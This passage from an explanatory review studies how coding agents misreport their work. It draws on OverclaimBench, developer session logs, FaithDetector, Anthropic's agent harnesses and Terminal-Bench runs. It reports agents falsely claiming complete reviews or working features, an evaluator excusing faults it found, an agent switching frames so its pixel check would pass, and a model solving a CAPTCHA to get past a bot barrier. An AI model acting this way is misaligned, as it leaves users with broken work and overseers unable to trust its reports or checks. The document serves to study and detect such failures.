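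The false claims probably did not cause the missed defects, because agents make them after they finish reading, and the agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects. Those agents did worse partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. The mix of scenarios may affect the other groups too, so the 1.8 figure does not isolate the effect of incomplete reading.

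A false claim of a complete review does harm later by giving the user no reason to look again. Of the 1,702 defects that agents missed, 993 were in reviews with a misleading report. An agent that admits it read only some of the proofs may find fewer errors, but the user knows the rest still need checking.

Agents that read every file still missed about a third of the defects, so even a truthful claim to have read everything is limited evidence of a sound review. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model one of the faulty proofs and asked for the usual sign-off. Some runs approved the proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument. These runs also stated that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking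 the text, but they treat this as an interpretation.

### Is it wrong to skip files?

A competent human reviewer doesn't always read everything. An experienced auditor may start with the code that handles money and search the rest for known warning signs. A planner may need only a fraction of 519 backlog documents. By this argument, some of the 67.9% of runs with an untouched file may have been sensible uses of time.

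This is a fair objection to the 67.9%. The touch rule partly answers it by counting a file as touched if a search displays one unique line from it. But if a search finds nothing in a file, the file still counts as untouched, even though the agent has learned that the pattern is absent. In one release check, Opus 5 said it had read about 100 files in full and covered the other 120 or so with targeted searches. Under the rule, it left 54 files untouched, all in the groups it said it had only searched.

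The objection is much weaker against the 52.8%, because an agent that reads selectively can say so. The judge classed that release check as an admission because Opus 5 had described its method accurately. In a proof review, the same model reported that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and called a group of 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A user can then decide whether to ask for more.

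Omissions are harder to judge. In another release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and then named the parts it had inspected. All of this was true, but it had never opened 85 of the files. Some readers would notice that compiling a file is not the same as reading it, but others would assume a complete review. The prompt had asked the agent to explain its scope, so it should have mentioned the unopened files.

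The touch rule also lets some exaggerated claims through. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, and the benchmark accepted the claim because the model had touched every file, although it had seen only 57% of the lines. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

### How far to trust the figures

Errors by the LLM judge can affect the division into admissions, omissions and overclaims, but not the share of incomplete runs, which software alone calculates. The judge had an easier task than Advani's judges because it had a reliable list of the untouched files and only had to interpret the agent's wording.

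Smyth and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 705 of them. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or had just failed to mention the gap, so the 80.4% is more stable than the 52.8%. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, as Im's was, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels for the full set.

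Manual review can change such labels. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, the author reread 15 messages provisionally flagged as overclaims and overturned two of the flags. One of those two messages began by saying that the requested functions were not implemented. The study checked claims against hidden tests rather than the agent's own record, so its error rate doesn't carry over to OverclaimBench.

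The scenarios limit the results more than the judge does. There are only five, and Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by testing successive versions on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They also chose large collections with defects spread across several files, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% and 80.4% are therefore rates for long, demanding reviews, not for coding agents in general. To keep the planted defects out of future training data, the team shares the files and code only with vetted researchers, so outsiders cannot freely rerun the benchmark or relabel its reports.

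## Work reports in real developer sessions

Session logs published by developers show everyday programming better than OverclaimBench does. They mostly cover the last step of a pipeline, where a person reads the completion report and decides whether to trust it. A few also show one agent passing a claim to another.

### The "10/10 tasks" session

In one session, a developer asked a coding agent to recheck task 211 item by item and confirm that everything was finished and the feature worked. The agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place and the feature was complete end to end. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because the column `extra_ips` did not exist.

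Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this exchange, translated from Chinese, as their example of an inaccurate self-report in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. The agent named three checks, and the developer added a fourth.

| Check | Who made it | Could it reveal the missing column? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation checklist | Agent | No, it covers only what the documents list |
| "Code touchpoints" | Agent | Only if the agent compared the code with the actual database |
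| "Executable verification" | Agent | Depends on what ran, which the agent did not specify |
| Adding an extra IP address | Developer | Yes, at once |

Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the conversation. The agent may have forgotten the column, or it may have written the code to create it without updating the developer's database. In the second case, a test on a new database would pass, but the feature would still fail for the developer.

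The agent was acting as a reviewer here, and its ten completed items are records of work done. ChatDev's verifier approved the chess program after checks that had little to do with chess, but this developer had explicitly asked whether the feature worked.

### What developers complained about

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers had exported with SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains logs from developers who had agreed to public recording. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, and others used a command-line agent such as Claude Code.

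The researchers looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer visibly objected. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted candidate episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded candidates that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

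Inaccurate self-reports appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640. Only violations of an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreadings of the developer's intent (26.95%) were more common. In more than a quarter of the self-report episodes, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents' reports are wrong. A false report produces no episode if nobody notices it or the developer silently works around it. The second pass also removed about 4,900 candidates because the log did not contain enough of the agent's actions to prove that it had skipped the work. That was a sensible precaution, but some of those candidates may have been false claims of completed work.

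Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell while the share of those episodes involving inaccurate self-reports rose, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The rise is statistically significant when Tang and colleagues combine all sessions. The share also rose within editor sessions and within command-line sessions, but not significantly. Command-line sessions have a higher share of self-report episodes than editor sessions (26.66% against 20.36%) and are concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix of sessions may account for part of the trend.

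### Claims that agents took back

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined such complaints more closely in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim *unfaithful* if the agent's records contradict it or do not support it. Starting from 1,221 of Tang's self-report annotations, they kept only cases in which the developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, which left 395 claims. They classified 339 of these, but the records for the other 56 were not enough to determine what had gone wrong.

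| Category | What the agent did | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success (69.3%) | Claimed completeness when a required part was missing | 110 |
| | Promised behaviour that fails under a condition the claim covers | 71 |
| | Treated an edit or a limited check as proof that a feature works | 56 |
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | Misreported the result of a check | 21 |
| | Misreported what it had done or when | 13 |
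| | Gave a wrong number | 11 |
| Faulty technical explanations (12.4%) | Presented a possible cause as established | 25 |
| | Stated an incorrect technical rule | 17 |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Credited work to the wrong feature or component | 13 |
| | Credited work to the wrong version | 12 |
| | Named the wrong source of information | 3 |

Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the counts add up to more than 339.

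Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the main code repository and reported "Done". But the pull request (the proposed change that the developer wanted updated) drew on a contributor's separate copy of the repository, so the push did not update it. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

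Gaps similar to all three in the clinic example appeared in these sessions. One agent tested a plugin with a mock client, much as the clinic's implementer used a fake mail sender, and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Another agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results, but the user interface kept requesting 100. A third added a dropdown menu to a form and reported "All changes are in place", although separate controls on the same page still used text boxes.

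Evidence that work is finished can also come from the wrong version of a program. After pushing a fix, an agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on an older version. The new version had not started yet.

The 69.3% figure covers claims that a developer noticed and the agent later conceded. A broken feature is easier to notice than a wrong technical explanation, which may never come up again, so overstated success could make up a larger share of this collection than of unfaithful claims in general.

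### The cost to users

Yang and colleagues measured the follow-up in 286 cases where they could tell when work on the problem began and ended.

| Follow-up per case | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent tool calls | 35.2 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Agent response and execution time | 12.71 minutes | 5.57 minutes | 32.31 minutes |

A minority of long cases raises the averages. The time covers only the agent's responses and tool use, not the pauses before each user message, when the developer may have been reading, testing or doing something else. How much time the developers lost is therefore unknown.

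The 12.71 minutes also include time spent on repairs and unfinished work, much of which the agent would have had to do even if it had reported honestly. Measuring how much time the false claim added would require a comparison with similar cases in which the agent disclosed the problem from the start.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The rate was still 30.71% after the researchers excluded the messages that first challenged a claim. They did not match the two groups by the state of the task, so the broken software may have caused some of the dissatisfaction.

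Across all types of complaint, Tang and colleagues found that 90.50% of episodes wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust but did not damage the code or other systems. That result depended on people checking the work. In the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases and corrected itself without prompting in only 2.99%.

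In the larger, current version of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. An unattended pipeline would have no user to raise these objections.

### How common unfaithful reports are

To estimate prevalence, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and took one work report from each, whether or not anyone had complained about it. One researcher compared the claims in 435 reports with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They did not label a claim unfaithful just because it was untested.

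They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The claims include wrong numbers and unsupported explanations, and the paper does not report how many of the 162 reports falsely claimed that the work was complete. The 69.3% from the admitted claims can't be used to estimate that number, because those claims came from a different and much more selective sample.

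Other studies give far lower figures for narrower problems. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, that found severe overselling of task success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. These descriptions serve as work reports for code reviewers.

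Gong and colleagues used a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The score's three parts measure whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, whether the types of file it mentions did change, and whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as a mismatch. An agent could claim that a broken feature works and still score well if it described the right kind of change at a suitable length. Even on 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score found only 55% of the mismatches. The 1.7% and the 37.24% are therefore not competing estimates of the same thing.

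The researchers classified 432 partly or clearly mismatched pull request descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the code did not contain. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a clear mismatch and 80.0% of the rest. Accepted pull requests with a clear mismatch took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others.

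GitHub Copilot accounts for much of the difference in acceptance. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the others. Some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished, since the researchers warn reviewers to look for placeholder descriptions, such as a note that the agent is starting work. The association between mismatched descriptions and lower acceptance remained after the researchers controlled for the agent and the size of the change, but the study cannot show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

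### When another agent reads the report

A false claim can outlast the conversation if the agent writes it into a file that later sessions use. In one of Yang's cases, an agent added four items to a list of six pending jobs and reported a total of 14. It had also put the wrong number in the project's status file. It corrected the file only after the user asked where the extra items had come from.

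In another case, a delegated assessment suggested that an audio component might not be receiving sound. The main agent then told the user as fact that the component's output carried no audio, though nothing in the record had isolated that component as the cause. Sun and colleagues found that handoffs can weaken a binding condition, and this handoff made a tentative claim sound certain.

Neither example shows how often false claims mislead a later agent, a question Yang and colleagues leave to future work. Tang and colleagues found that developers complained in 51.9% of sessions if the previous session in the same repository contained a complaint, and in 33.6% otherwise. False reports might contribute to this pattern, but a difficult codebase or a demanding developer would also produce it.

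In these logs, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. Tang's study merged subagents' outputs into the main agent's turns, and Yang's published results do not separate sessions with subagents from those without, so neither shows whether delegation made reports less accurate.

### How FaithDetector checks a report

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report before anyone acts on it. The model receives the complete report and the *trajectory* that led to it. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the records, looking for the four kinds of error in the taxonomy. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. Advani's text classifiers instead flag a whole run based on its wording.

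In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The saved code used a "Load more" button instead, and FaithDetector caught the difference.

The researchers compared it with the same model given the same material and a single request to find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. The published percentages imply the following counts.

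| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

FaithDetector's F1 is 842 / (842 + 63 + 42), or 88.9%, for unfaithful claims and 97.2% for faithful claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

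The 12.64-point advantage over the baseline is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that the taxonomy is responsible. FaithDetector was instructed to examine claims one by one, while the baseline was given only a general request. Simply telling the baseline to check every claim might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors the detector makes.

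Some disagreements depend on how much proof a claim needs. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there. A completion gate with that standard would block some correct work.

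### A faithful report of unfinished work

FaithDetector checks whether an agent's claims match its records, not whether the work meets the request. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately. For the plugin that hung, they suggest reporting that the test with a mock client passed but that startup in the real program had not been checked. This would tell the user what to test next, but the plugin would still hang, and an orchestrator that took a "faithful" verdict as permission to finish would deliver it.

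Omissions are harder for such a detector to catch. The clinic's implementer could truthfully report that every planned part had code and a passing test, without mentioning that staff could not cancel appointments.

Rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims could make omissions more common, since an agent can score well by saying less. Yang and colleagues therefore propose scoring the task and the report separately, and using tests that include an overly cautious report as well as a false one. They have not yet tested whether such feedback makes reports more accurate without reducing how much work the agents finish.

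## Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Checking an agent's report against its records shows whether the agent did what it claims. Deciding whether a project is finished also requires a list of what the product must do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two designs built around such a list, in November 2025 and March 2026. Both change the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its tools, files, instructions and stopping rules. One aim was to stop agents from declaring a project finished too early.

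### A list on which everything starts as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) uses the example of building a copy of the company's chat site, claude.ai. A project of this size doesn't fit into one session, and each new session starts with no memory of the last. Given only a short request, Claude failed in two ways. In some sessions it tried to build everything at once and filled the context window halfway through a feature. In others, later in the project, it saw that much of the site existed and, with no description of what was missing, declared the job done.

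Anthropic therefore gave the first session to an "initializer" agent, which expands the user's request into a file of more than 200 features. Each entry describes a feature, lists steps for testing it and has a "passes" field that starts as false. One entry requires the New Chat button to create a new conversation, and its steps include clicking the button and checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar. In each later session, an agent picks the most important unfinished feature, works only on that, and leaves notes and a saved version of the code for the next session.

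An unbuilt feature now counts as a failure until an agent changes its entry, so a half-finished site can no longer look complete just because nobody has reported a problem.

The coding agents are told to change only the "passes" field, and that removing or editing tests is unacceptable because it could lead to missing or faulty features. Anthropic also stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, after finding that Claude was less likely to overwrite it inappropriately than a Markdown text file. These measures make tampering less likely but don't prevent it. TeamBench, by contrast, used operating-system permissions to limit what each role could edit.

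The agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes, so a "true" in the file is still what Dotta calls a producer's claim. Anthropic calls the initializer and the coder separate agents, but according to a footnote, they differ only in their first prompt.

Anthropic tried to make that claim more reliable by changing how the agent tested. Without instructions to test in a browser, Claude tended to mark features complete after running small code tests or sending requests directly to the server, and it sometimes missed that a feature did not work for a user. When instructed to use a browser as a person would, it found and fixed bugs that were not obvious from the code. Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic but gives no figures. Claude still couldn't see the alert boxes that the browser itself draws, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

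The agent also began each session by testing the running site: it opened a chat, sent a message and waited for a reply. This guards against "true" entries that are no longer accurate, but only for the site's basic functions.

The post left open whether specialised agents, such as one for quality assurance, would do better than a single general one. Anthropic's next design used three specialised agents.

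### Three roles and a contract

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) separated building from judging because agents asked to assess their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

His design divides the work into *sprints*, each covering one feature, and proceeds as follows:

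1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
2. The generator chooses a feature, then proposes what it will build and how to verify it.
3. The evaluator reviews the proposal. The two agents write files back and forth until they agree on a *sprint contract*, which defines "done" before the generator writes any code.
4. The generator builds the feature, assesses its own work and hands it over.
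5. The evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, a browser automation tool, and tests the interface, the server and the database against the contract.
6. The evaluator grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of the faults.

Rajasekaran told the planner to avoid detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would carry through to everything built from them. The contract supplies the missing detail one feature at a time. In one project, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for a level editor.

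A single low grade can therefore fail a sprint even if the other three are high, just as one failed check decides the result in ThinkingBox. For example, a sprint that scores 3 for functionality and 9 for everything else averages 7.5, but it fails if functionality needs a 6.

An evaluator working to this design would have to play ChatDev's chess game before approving it.

### One request, two builds

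To compare the harness with a single agent, Rajasekaran gave both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The program had to include a level editor, a sprite editor for drawing the game's images, behaviours for characters and objects, and a mode for playing the game. The harness and the single agent both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Lone agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
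| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Editors | Present, but with much wasted screen space | Better layout and a richer sprite editor |
| Guidance on what to create first | None | Still unclear |
| Playing the game | Characters appeared but did not respond to input | Rajasekaran could move a character and play |
| Faults he noticed in play | The central function did not work | A character overlapped a platform, and a wall he could not jump blocked his way |

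In the lone agent's program, the character definitions were not properly connected to the software that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was. A reviewer who looked only for the requested editors and a play mode would have found them all.

In the full harness, the evaluator found faults of a similar kind during the sprints.

| What the contract required | What the evaluator found |
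|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with the chosen tile | Tiles appeared only at the start and end points |
| A user can select and delete a character's starting point | The Delete key needed two selections, but a click set only one |
| A user can reorder animation frames through the server | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error |

The code for filling a rectangle existed, but releasing the mouse did not trigger it correctly. Using the tool revealed this at once, whereas a text search like the one in Vitaly D.'s pipeline would have found the function and marked the criterion as met.

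The comparison is much weaker evidence that the three roles caused the better result. The harness ran 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much, and Rajasekaran does not report what a lone agent would have achieved with the same budget. The harness agents also worked from the planner's longer specification, so the improvement could have come from the planner, the evaluator or the extra work. Each system ran only once, and the ThinkingBox results show how much a model's success can vary when it repeats a task.

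Rajasekaran also designed the harness, chose the request and judged the outcome, and his employer makes the model. Whether a character moves is easier to judge fairly than whether a layout is polished, but someone outside Anthropic still needs to repeat the test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) reports the company's claims and quotes praise from two LinkedIn users, but includes no independent test.

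### Evaluators that excused what they found

Rajasekaran writes that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent". In early runs, he watched the evaluator find real problems, convince itself that they weren't serious and approve the work. The robot agents in RUIBench similarly reported a fallen domino and still declared the task complete. The evaluator also tested superficially, so it missed less obvious bugs.

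Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from his own and rewrote its instructions. He needed several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly.

He doesn't report how often the evaluator approved faulty work before or after these changes, or how often it rejected correct work. The second figure matters because a stricter evaluator can reject good work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Im's tests. Tuning an evaluator to agree with one person makes that person's taste part of the standard. Another developer would have to repeat at least some of the tuning for a different kind of product.

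### Where the request can still go missing

The feature list and the contract are both an agent's interpretation of the request. If the initializer had left cancellation by staff out of a list for the Berlin clinic, an agent could correctly mark every entry "true" even though staff still couldn't cancel appointments on the site.

The rule that protects the list would then also preserve the omission. A coding agent may change only the "passes" field, so if it noticed the missing function, it could not add it to the list without breaking its instructions. A safer rule would forbid deletions but let an agent propose additions for someone to compare with the request.

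The 2026 design adds a review in which the evaluator can object to each contract before work begins. Rajasekaran describes the contract as a bridge from the specification to something testable, but he doesn't say whether the evaluator also sees the user's original sentence. If it sees only the specification, it can check that the generator follows the plan but not that the plan covers the request. *HTN-Orchestrate* avoids this problem by giving its verifier the original objective. But an agent that sees the original wording may still misread it and write a test with the same mistake, which can also happen when a planner writes the checks.

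A long feature list can give a false impression of coverage. According to the documentation for *autonomous coding*, a software package that also uses an initializer and a coding agent, the prompt sets the number of features at 200, and users can reduce it to between 20 and 50 for a quicker demonstration. In that package, at least, the number is a setting rather than the result of analyzing what the user needs.

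An agent can also add things to the request. Rajasekaran told his planner to be ambitious and to look for places to include AI features. For the game maker, it wrote a specification with 16 features, including sound, an AI-assisted level designer and links for sharing games, none of which the user had asked for. Some users would welcome these additions, and a one-sentence request leaves out many details. When Rajasekaran tried the generator without a planner, it built a less complete program. But with a longer specification, the evaluator may fail a sprint because of a feature nobody requested, and the generator will spend the user's money fixing it.

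The wording of the grading criteria can affect the product. In an earlier experiment with web pages, Rajasekaran gave the generator and evaluator the same criteria. The phrase "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, first drafts were better than those made without the criteria. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but they did not always match the preferences of Rajasekaran, who had written the criteria and regularly liked a middle version better than the last.

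### Thirty-five reports that everything was verified

Many agents have neither a contract nor a separate evaluator and must decide how to check their own work. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined in detail the results of one such agent, the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness. It attempted 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of difficult command-line work, and failed 45. The study's agents each worked alone, so it tests how an implementer checks its own work when there is no handoff.

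Of the 45 failed runs, 35 ended with a closing report, and in all 35 the agent stated that it had verified all the specified requirements. The agent solved the other 18 tasks. If it had also made this statement in all 18, it would have been right in 18 of 53 cases, or 34%. The agent's overall success rate was 29%, so a user would have learned very little from the report about whether the agent had solved the task.

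Lost memory does not explain these failures. The harness shortened the agent's history in only one of the 63 tasks, and in that case it kept the location of the required file, the measured scores and a point to resume from.

In three of the 35 runs, the agent saw a discrepancy during its own checks but dismissed it, blaming a defect in its test, a fix it had already made or behaviour that existed before it started. The benchmark's grader later failed the dismissed item in all three runs. Rajasekaran's early evaluator made the same kind of mistake, so separating the roles is not enough to prevent it.

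### Why checking again did not help

One task required a design for an 8-bit game-console chip whose video output, in simulation, had to match a reference frame pixel for pixel. The task stated this requirement but did not include the frame, only a test program for the console. The agent therefore wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with the model's.

This worked at first, and real repairs reduced the mismatch by a factor of more than 100. But a small difference remained, and instead of repairing it, the agent changed the comparison. It compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the chip, found no difference and took this as proof that the output was exact.

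The openJiuwen harness has a rule for this situation, which prompts an agent to check every stated requirement again before it finishes. The agent spent seven more turns doing so, but it used the same comparison and again reported a pixel-exact result. The grader found that 123 of the 61,440 pixels (0.2%) were wrong.

The agent could compare the chip's output image with its own model of what that image should be, but not with the hidden reference. A match would show that the chip was right only if the model was also right, and repeating the comparison could not test that assumption. The agent had also stopped comparing corresponding frames, so the result would have been invalid even with a perfect model.

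The reminder to check again appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks. In the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely, it sometimes led to more testing but never decided the outcome.

The same model passed the console task in another harness, DeepSeek Harness. There too, it had to devise its own comparison, but it reached zero mismatches by fixing the remaining defect. An agent can therefore produce the right result without seeing the grader's reference, but it can't confirm this from its own comparison alone. A user who reads "pixel-exact" in both reports can't tell which one is true.

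Li and colleagues conclude that checking agents' work cannot replace giving them the criterion. This conclusion is reasonable for the console, but they did not rerun the failed tasks with the criterion visible, so the number of failures it would have prevented is unknown. They reviewed only one combination of model and harness in full, with one counted run per task. Visible tests do not prevent every failure either, because agents passed the data-table tests without building the library.

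A separate evaluator would have been missing the same frame. The 0.2% difference might be impossible to see on the screen, and a second model of the console could also be wrong. But if two agents built their models independently, a disagreement between them would at least reveal a problem. A contract agreed in advance to compare frame 40 with frame 40 could also have helped, because switching to frame 60 would have broken it.

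Rules that keep an agent working can also cause harm. In a task from another benchmark, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there. A third, openJiuwen, treated the pause as an unfinished round and twice told the model to continue. The model then used speech recognition to solve the audio version and completed the task. That run scored full marks and the other two scored zero, although many companies would want the agent to stop and ask. Li and colleagues recommend giving the model a way to report that a step needs a person.

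### Rules that go stale

Some safeguards in Anthropic's harness addressed the behavior of a particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it treated as the limit of its context window. Anthropic called this "context anxiety" and responded with resets, which cleared the window and started a new agent with a file describing the work so far. The behavior had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

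Dropping them also removed a handoff where requirements could be lost. The 2026 harness instead ran as one continuous session and automatically summarised older parts of the conversation, so requirements could still be lost in the summaries.

Rajasekaran tried to simplify the harness further because it was slow and expensive. He first removed many parts at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he then removed one at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, which gave him another reason to expect that the model would need less support.

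| Part of the harness | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Stop the model from finishing early | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Divide the work into manageable pieces | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after each sprint | Find faults during the build | Moved to the end of the build |
| Planner | Prevent the generator from building too little | Kept |
| Evaluator | Find missing and faulty functions | Kept, but not worth its cost on every task |

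Removing the sprints presumably removed their contracts too, although Rajasekaran doesn't say so. The evaluator would then judge the finished product against the planner's high-level specification, without an agreed list of tests.

He tested the simpler version by requesting a full music production program that runs in a browser. The work took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
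|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

After the first build, the evaluator praised the program's appearance but reported that users could not drag sound clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. The specification had explicitly required such functions. After the second build, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound from the microphone. A reviewer who looked at the program without using it could have approved both versions.

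The three evaluations cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. Acting on the first two sets of findings cost another $42.77, bringing the combined share to about 43%. A company that looks only at the evaluator's cost will underestimate the cost of a strict completion gate, though much of the $42.77 went to functions the first build should have included.

Rajasekaran reports that the final program had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls, and that he made a short piece of music with it. He doesn't say whether recording worked in the end. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could test the controls but not judge the music.

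After working with Opus 4.6, he concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone. The earlier formula for approved programs supports this. An evaluator that approves every correct program and rejects half of the faulty ones raises the share of correct programs among those approved to 50% if the generator is right 33% of the time, but only to about 97% if the generator is already right 95% of the time.

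To use that rule, a developer has to know how often the generator is right, and the evaluator is one of the few sources of that information. Removing the evaluator saves money, but the developer no longer learns what it would have caught. One solution is to drop the evaluator from routine use but keep evaluating a random sample of finished work.

False claims of completion continued after context anxiety ended, as Opus 5's results in OverclaimBench show. The choice of harness also still matters for newer models. On the same 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, Li and colleagues found that Opus 5 solved 30% in the harness PI, 49% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra did best in PI, where it solved 60%. With one run per task, small differences between harnesses mean little, but a gap of 27 points for the same model is hard to dismiss. A developer who changes models therefore has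 reason to test the whole harness again, including the parts that determine when work is finished.

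## Checks written by the planner and checks on the combined answer

In Rajasekaran's first harness, two agents agree on the tests for each feature before anyone builds it. Two research designs from 2026 handle verification differently. In VeriMAP, the planner writes the tests for every subtask as part of the plan, and no second agent reviews them. These tests are meant to make each sign-off more reliable. In Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration (VMAO), a verifier scores the agents' collected results to check whether they are enough to answer the user, and the system plans more work if too many are incomplete.

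### A planner that writes the tests

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built VeriMAP to catch results that look reasonable but aren't what the next agent needs. For example, an agent asked to summarise a document's key claim might summarise every paragraph instead. The system works as follows:

1. The planner splits the request into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. For each subtask it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, fixes their format and writes a set of checks.
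2. A coordinator takes the subtasks in order and gives each one to an executor, together with the earlier outputs it needs.
3. The executor returns its result in the required format.
4. A verifier runs every check on the result. Some checks are short Python programs that stop with an error if a condition is false. Others are instructions in plain language, which a language model applies. One failed check fails the subtask.
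5. After a failure, the executor tries again with feedback from the check. By default it gets three attempts.
6. If all three fail, the planner receives the failed plan and a record of the failure and writes a new plan. Work restarts from the first subtask. By default, the system gives up after five rounds.
7. Once every subtask has passed, the coordinator returns the output of the one marked as final.

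In the main experiments, the planner was GPT-4.1, while the executors and the verifier ran on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The planner is supposed to plan the overall task so that a weaker model can handle the parts, and the executors don't receive the whole request. The planner had no access to the benchmarks' own tests, so it had to base its checks on the question.

### Putting the answer back into the equation

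One of the test problems asks whether some value of x can never solve this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

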